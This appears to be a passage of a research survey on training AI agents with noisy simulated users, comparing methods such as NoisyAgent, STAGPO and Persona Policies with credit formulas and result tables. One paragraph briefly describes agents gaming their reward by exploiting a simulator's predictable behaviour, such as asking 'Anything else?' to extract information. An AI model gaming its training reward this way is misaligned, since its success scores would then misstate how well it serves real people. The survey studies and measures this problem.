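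The original requests excluded nearly all the plans the user would have accepted. One correct trade-off allowed 54% of them, weighted by how strongly the user felt about each, while the best of 14 agents allowed 32%. The gap was smaller in the final plans. A planning program found an acceptable plan 12% of the time with the original request, 55% with the correct trade-off and up to 47% with an agent's version.

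Showing plans worked better than asking questions. With the same model and number of exchanges, it raised a combined measure of accuracy by 9.7 points out of 100 for Gemini 3.6 Flash and 11.2 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The test included only tasks with a trade-off worth finding, so a user with firm requirements would gain less. In a check with 20 people, most accepted the planned trade-offs on behalf of a traveller described to them, but they mostly refused when the traveller didn't care about what was offered in return.

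The Lisbon traveller is a good example of this. She wrote that price didn't matter after she had read the list of hotels, and she may have learned from it that riverside rooms exist and cost more. If so, both of her messages are partly true, and the agent could record the trade-off as "a moderate price, or more for a room on the river". It would still have no reason to spend an extra €400 on her flights.

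Neither test can show how often real contradictions have this explanation, because CoPref users never revise a preference once formed and the planning test fixes the set of acceptable plans from the start. An agent can use what happened between the two messages as a clue. If it has just shown the user new options or explained something, the user is more likely to have learned something. If nothing has happened since the first message, a slip is more likely.

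## Does training on noisy users make agents more robust?

Training on noisy users usually makes agents better at handling the kinds of noise they trained on. In one test, however, agents trained with incomplete answers handled such answers no better than agents trained with complete ones. It is less clear whether training on noisy users prepares agents for other kinds of noise or for real people.

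### Imitation and trial and error

Developers train agents on simulated users in two main ways. One is imitation, also called supervised fine-tuning. A capable model works through many tasks with a simulated user, and the developer keeps only the dialogues that end in success. The agent then learns to predict each step the capable model took from the conversation up to that point, so a dialogue in which that model took 20 steps gives 20 training examples.

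In reinforcement learning, the method behind SteerSearch, the agent learns from rewards for its own attempts. A common form, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the agent attempt the same task several times and gives each attempt credit for how far it beat the average:

credit = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If one attempt in four succeeds, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The success gets a credit of 1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. Training then makes every step of the successful attempt more likely and every step of the failed attempts less likely, even if one of those steps was a good question.

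Neither method teaches an agent much about situations that never come up in training. For example, an agent whose tools can fulfil every training request never has to decline one. Shim and colleagues measured the effect by fine-tuning three small models on successful MultiWOZ dialogues between GPT-4.1-mini and a cooperative user. Success with cooperative users rose from mostly below 4% to over 90%. But one model, Qwen2.5-3B, scored 91.6% with cooperative users, 73.0% with incomplete messages and 61.2% when users asked for unavailable services.

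When users made such requests, this model refetched documentation 1.9 times per dialogue, compared with less than 0.1 times with cooperative users. When messages were incomplete, it invented parameter names about five times as often as with cooperative users. Shim and colleagues say both faults are worse than in models without this training. That is mostly true of the refetching, but four of the five larger models they compare invented parameter names more often than any of the fine-tuned ones.

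### Adding noisy dialogues to the examples

They then trained Qwen2.5-3B again on 1,308 dialogues, the same number as before, but made 60% of them noisy. In an even mix, each of the four difficult behaviours appeared in 15% of the dialogues. In a weighted mix, incomplete messages appeared in 30% and the other three behaviours in 10% each.

| User in the test | Cooperative dialogues only | Even mix | Weighted mix |
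|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 91.6% | 93.5% | 91.6% |
| Unavailable services | 61.2% | 85.7% | 85.7% |
| Tangents | 83.1% | 87.4% | 85.7% |
| Impatience | 85.1% | 89.6% | 87.6% |
| Incomplete messages | 73.0% | 78.4% | 82.3% |
| Average | 78.8% | 86.9% | 86.6% |

The even mix raised every score, including the one with cooperative users. The biggest gain, 24.5 points, was on requests for unavailable services, presumably because the training data now included examples of how to handle them and carry on.

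The weighted mix scores 3.9 points higher than the even mix on incomplete messages, but about 2 points lower with cooperative, impatient and digressing users. If all users either send incomplete messages or are cooperative (where the loss is 1.9 points), the weighted mix is better overall when more than about a third send incomplete messages. However, each score comes from 356 runs, so differences of 2 to 4 points could be chance.

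The same simulator produced the same four behaviours in training and in the test, so the experiment shows that a small model can learn to handle particular kinds of difficult users, but not that it can handle new kinds. Training isn't always necessary, since ClarifyAgent improved small models' decisions about when to ask just by having them follow a procedure.

### NoisyAgent: adding noise as the agent improves

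Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act under Noise*, use reinforcement learning instead. Their method, NoisyAgent, adds two kinds of noise to the training tasks:

- Before a task starts, a language model rewrites the instructions for the simulated user to make its messages ambiguous, inconsistent or full of irrelevant detail. The goal stays the same, so the scoring program still works.
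- During the task, the software alters some tool results, so that the agent receives an error, half an answer, a wrong answer or too much information.

The agent makes many attempts at each task, and at most half of them are noisy. NoisyAgent calculates credit separately for the clean and the noisy attempts. Suppose three of four clean attempts succeed and one of four noisy attempts does. Pooling all eight would give every success a credit of 1. With separate groups, each clean success gets 0.58 and the noisy success gets 1.73, because succeeding was harder with noise. Separate groups also keep the agent from getting negative credit merely because an attempt was noisy.

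For each step, training then tries to increase this quantity, averaged over all attempts:

min(ρ × credit, clip(ρ) × credit)

Here ρ is the updated model's probability of taking the step, divided by the model's probability of taking it at the time. The clip function keeps ρ between 0.8 and 1.28. Once a good step has become 28% more likely, or a bad one 20% less likely, the formula stops rewarding further change in that direction during that update. This prevents a few lucky attempts from changing the model too much at once.

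Training starts without noise. The software tracks the gap between the agent's success rates on clean and noisy attempts at the same tasks. When the gap for one type of noise falls below 5 percentage points, the software makes that noise more severe and applies it to more attempts. For example, it would increase the noise for an agent that succeeds on 60% of clean attempts and 57% of noisy ones.

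Chen and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models and tested them on τ²-bench and VitaBench, with and without the noise that Wang and colleagues designed for *AgentNoiseBench*. The table averages the six scenarios. The middle column shows results for models trained without noise using GSPO, the reinforcement learning method on which NoisyAgent builds.

| Model and test | No training | Training without noise | NoisyAgent |
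|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, clean | 19% | 29% | 30% |
| Qwen3-8B, noisy | 15% | 22% | 26% |
| Qwen3-32B, clean | 29% | 36% | 38% |
| Qwen3-32B, noisy | 21% | 27% | 32% |

Models trained with NoisyAgent score highest in every scenario, and they do slightly better on the clean tests too, though ordinary training, without noise, accounts for over half of the improvement on the noisy tests. Noise lowers success by about a quarter in relative terms both in untrained models and in those trained without noise, but by only about 14% in those trained with NoisyAgent.

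To see which parts of the method matter, Chen and colleagues removed them one at a time with Qwen3-8B on the delivery tasks:

| Version | Noisy test | Clean test |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 21.5% | 22.3% |
| Fixed noise level | 20.0% | 21.5% |
| No noise | 16.0% | 21.3% |
| Noise in every attempt | 13.3% | 14.8% |
| No training | 11.8% | 13.8% |

An agent trained with noise in every attempt performs barely better than one with no training, so training needs to mix clean and noisy attempts. Raising the noise level gradually seems much less important, and its 1.5-point benefit could be due to chance.

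Chen and colleagues also looked at 23 noisy retail tasks that NoisyAgent solved and the untrained model didn't. In 78% of them, the untrained model had gathered all the information it needed but never took the final action. In one of these, the customer confirmed the return of a keyboard and a mouse, but the model began recommending desk lamps instead of processing the return. This comparison doesn't show whether ordinary training would have fixed the same fault.

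NoisyAgent hasn't been tested on unseen noise. The test uses largely the same types of noise as training, and no experiment leaves one type out of training to see whether the agent can still handle it. The results also combine user noise with tool noise, so the benefit with noisy users alone is unknown. The paper's main text describes newly generated training tasks, but its appendix lists tasks from τ²-bench and VitaBench themselves. If the agent trained on those benchmark tasks, its scores may be higher than they would be on unfamiliar ones. The comparison with models trained without noise is still fair, because they would have had the same advantage.

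### Training with incomplete answers

Early work on reinforcement learning with simulated users mostly used cooperative ones. UserRL, from 2025, provides standard training tasks such as travel planning and persuasion, with a language model as the user. PPP rewrites precise requests into vague ones and rewards the agent for productivity, proactivity and personalisation together. According to *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, the agent learns to ask clarifying questions only when it needs to.

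With PPP, the agent has to clarify a vague request. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every User Says It All*, studied what happens when the answers themselves arrive incomplete. (Bao also led the work on *DRIFT-BENCH*.) Their software replaced each sentence of the simulated user's replies with "[inaudible]" 20% or 40% of the time. The user didn't know what the agent had missed, much like someone on a bad phone line. They trained two Qwen3.5 models with GRPO on τ²-bench retail tasks and on ToolWOZ, a set of booking tasks. These are the success rates for the larger model, which has 4 billion parameters:

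| Users in training | τ²-bench, complete answers | τ²-bench, 40% missing | ToolWOZ, complete answers | ToolWOZ, 40% missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 46.7% | 32.0% | 77.3% | 69.0% |
| Complete answers | 53.9% | 41.2% | 85.5% | 74.6% |
| 40% missing | 47.1% | 39.2% | 85.9% | 74.8% |

Agents trained on answers with missing sentences handled such answers no better than agents trained on complete answers, and on τ²-bench they scored lower when answers were complete. Mixing noise levels or raising them gradually didn't reliably help either. A few versions scored about 3 points higher, but repeated runs of a single set-up differed by up to 6 points.

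This seems to conflict with NoisyAgent's results. The difference may arise because an agent can learn to use the clues in an ambiguous or rambling message, but gets none from a deleted sentence. NoisyAgent's gains may also come mainly from its tool noise, or from the way it groups clean and noisy attempts. Its models were also larger. Nobody has tested these explanations against each other.

Asking more questions didn't solve the problem. When a prompt warned the agent that replies might be incomplete, it asked about five times as often after a gap, but success changed by less than 2 points. Bao and colleagues also restarted 150 dialogues at a point where a detail seemed to have been lost. Restoring the lost text raised success by 11 points. Asking the user once, at that point, to repeat it recovered 41% of this gain, or 25% in the 105 cases that passed a later check. Asking after every gap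 recovered only 12%. The agent had trouble telling which gaps mattered to the task.

GRPO is poorly suited to teaching this, because it gives a useful question the same credit as every other step in the dialogue. Bao and colleagues therefore propose STAGPO, which gives extra credit to individual steps:

1. Before each action, the agent writes a hidden note of what the task needs, what is missing and how it is filling the gap.
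2. The software finds steps from different attempts whose notes describe the same situation, for example a restaurant booking for which the agent knows the area and the day but not the number of people.
3. It compares how those attempts ended and gives more credit to the steps that led to success, especially quick success.

Suppose three attempts reach the restaurant situation. In the first, the agent asks for the number of people and finishes four turns later. In the second, it repeats its search and finishes eight turns later. In the third, it never finishes. STAGPO reduces the value of success by 5% for each remaining turn, so the three steps are worth 0.81, 0.66 and 0, with an average of 0.49. The question therefore gets the most extra credit, and the step in the unfinished attempt loses some.

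With 40% of sentences missing in both training and testing, STAGPO scored 81.5% on ToolWOZ with the larger model, compared with 74.8% for GRPO. With the smaller, 2-billion-parameter model, STAGPO scored 76.8% and GRPO 72.0%. STAGPO also outscored GRPO when 20% of sentences were missing, a level not used in training.

Much of this gain comes from better credit assignment, though. When STAGPO trained the larger model only with complete answers, it still scored 80.8% when tested with missing sentences, so noisy training added less than 1 point. It added about 4 points for the smaller model. On τ²-bench, STAGPO beat the next-best method by only 1 point with the larger model.

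Bao and colleagues also tried UserRL's way of assigning credit. On ToolWOZ, it roughly matched GRPO when answers were complete. With 40% of sentences missing, it scored 57.9% with the smaller model and 59.1% with the larger one, far below GRPO. Part of the gap may come from the short round of imitation training before the UserRL run, because the smaller model also did worse with GRPO when it started that way. InfoPO, another recent method, did 2 to 3 points better than GRPO.

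Real users' omissions are probably harder for an agent to notice than gaps marked "[inaudible]", because a user who forgets to mention a date leaves no sign that something is missing.

### Do agents learn to handle people, or just the simulator?

An agent can earn rewards by exploiting a simulated user's predictable behavior. If the simulated user reveals everything in reply to "Anything else?", the agent may learn to ask that instead of a precise question. *EAU* (2026) notes that language models simulating users may leak information or make up answers, so it uses fixed rules to simulate the user in part of the training. These rules control exactly what the user reveals, but they produce less natural replies.

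Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested this objection with people. They trained copies of one small assistant, changing only the user simulator used in training. One simulator was an ordinary model prompted to play a user, the usual approach, also used by the earlier method CollabLLM. Another had learned to imitate real users' messages from WildChat. Then 283 people worked on a piece of writing with two assistants side by side and chose the better reply at each turn.

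People preferred the assistant trained with the role-playing model to the untrained assistant 51% of the time, which is no better than chance. They preferred the assistant trained with the imitation of real users to the untrained assistant 58% of the time, and to the assistant trained with the role-playing model 57% of the time.

Tests with different simulators suggest why. Language models scored the conversations out of 100:

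| Simulator in the test | Untrained assistant | Trained with the role-player | Trained with the imitation of real users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-player | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Imitation of real users | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |

The assistant trained with the role-player gained 20 points when tested with it, but only 12 with the other simulator. Giving the role-player varied personas, such as an impatient one, raised its assistant's score with the other simulator from 72.9 to 80.3, still slightly below 82.5. Using a larger role-playing model made no clear difference, but using a larger model to imitate real users produced a better assistant. The test covered only writing help, so it doesn't show whether the assistants would complete more tasks with tools.

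Chopra, Ghate and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Cooperative Simulators*, did test tool-using agents with people. Their method, Persona Policies, searches for instructions that make simulated users write more like real ones, such as a distracted commuter who answers only one question at a time. They fine-tuned Gemma 4 31B on successful τ²-bench dialogues, either with the standard simulator alone or with some of these users mixed in. Both versions trained on the same amount of data. Then 36 people held 239 chats with the two agents:

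| Result | Standard users only | With varied users |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | 29.5% | 36.4% |
| Unwanted actions | 18.6% | 10.2% |
| Tool calls per chat | 7.9 | 5.0 |
| Turns per chat | 13.5 | 15.2 |

The agent trained with varied users did better, although its chats were slightly longer. If the chats were split about evenly, a 7-point difference in success could be due to chance. The evidence on unwanted actions is somewhat stronger. On-screen cards gave participants facts a few at a time and suggested how to respond, so the chats weren't entirely natural.

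Chopra and colleagues came closer than Chen and colleagues to testing unseen noise. They tested both agents on four types of difficult user (sceptical, incoherent, impatient and confused) taken from another research group's work. Training with varied users raised success by 17% in relative terms on retail tasks, and by 8% on airline and retail tasks combined. SteerSearch's training also carried over to human-written conversations, but the writers weren't talking to the agent.

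The newest attempt, *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026), trained a user simulator on real conversations and on users' own accounts of what they were thinking. It also taught the simulator 13 difficult behaviours, such as gradually changing what counts as success or refusing to clarify. An agent trained with this simulator averaged 29.5 on eight sets of tasks, compared with 26.1 for an agent trained with GPT-5.5 as the user. The MIMESIS-trained agent also did better with each of the nine simulators in the test, none of which was used to train either agent.

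A further version raised the average to 31.1. After each dialogue, another model read the simulated user's private thoughts and wrote notes on how the agent could have responded better. Training used these notes to reinforce the more helpful parts of the agent's replies, but the finished agent works without the notes.

Phan and colleagues didn't separate the benefit of the human data from that of the difficult behaviours, or test the trained agents with people. Good results with unfamiliar simulators are encouraging but may not carry over to people. In the study by Suh and colleagues, the assistant trained with the role-player also improved with a simulator it hadn't trained with, yet people didn't prefer it to the untrained assistant.
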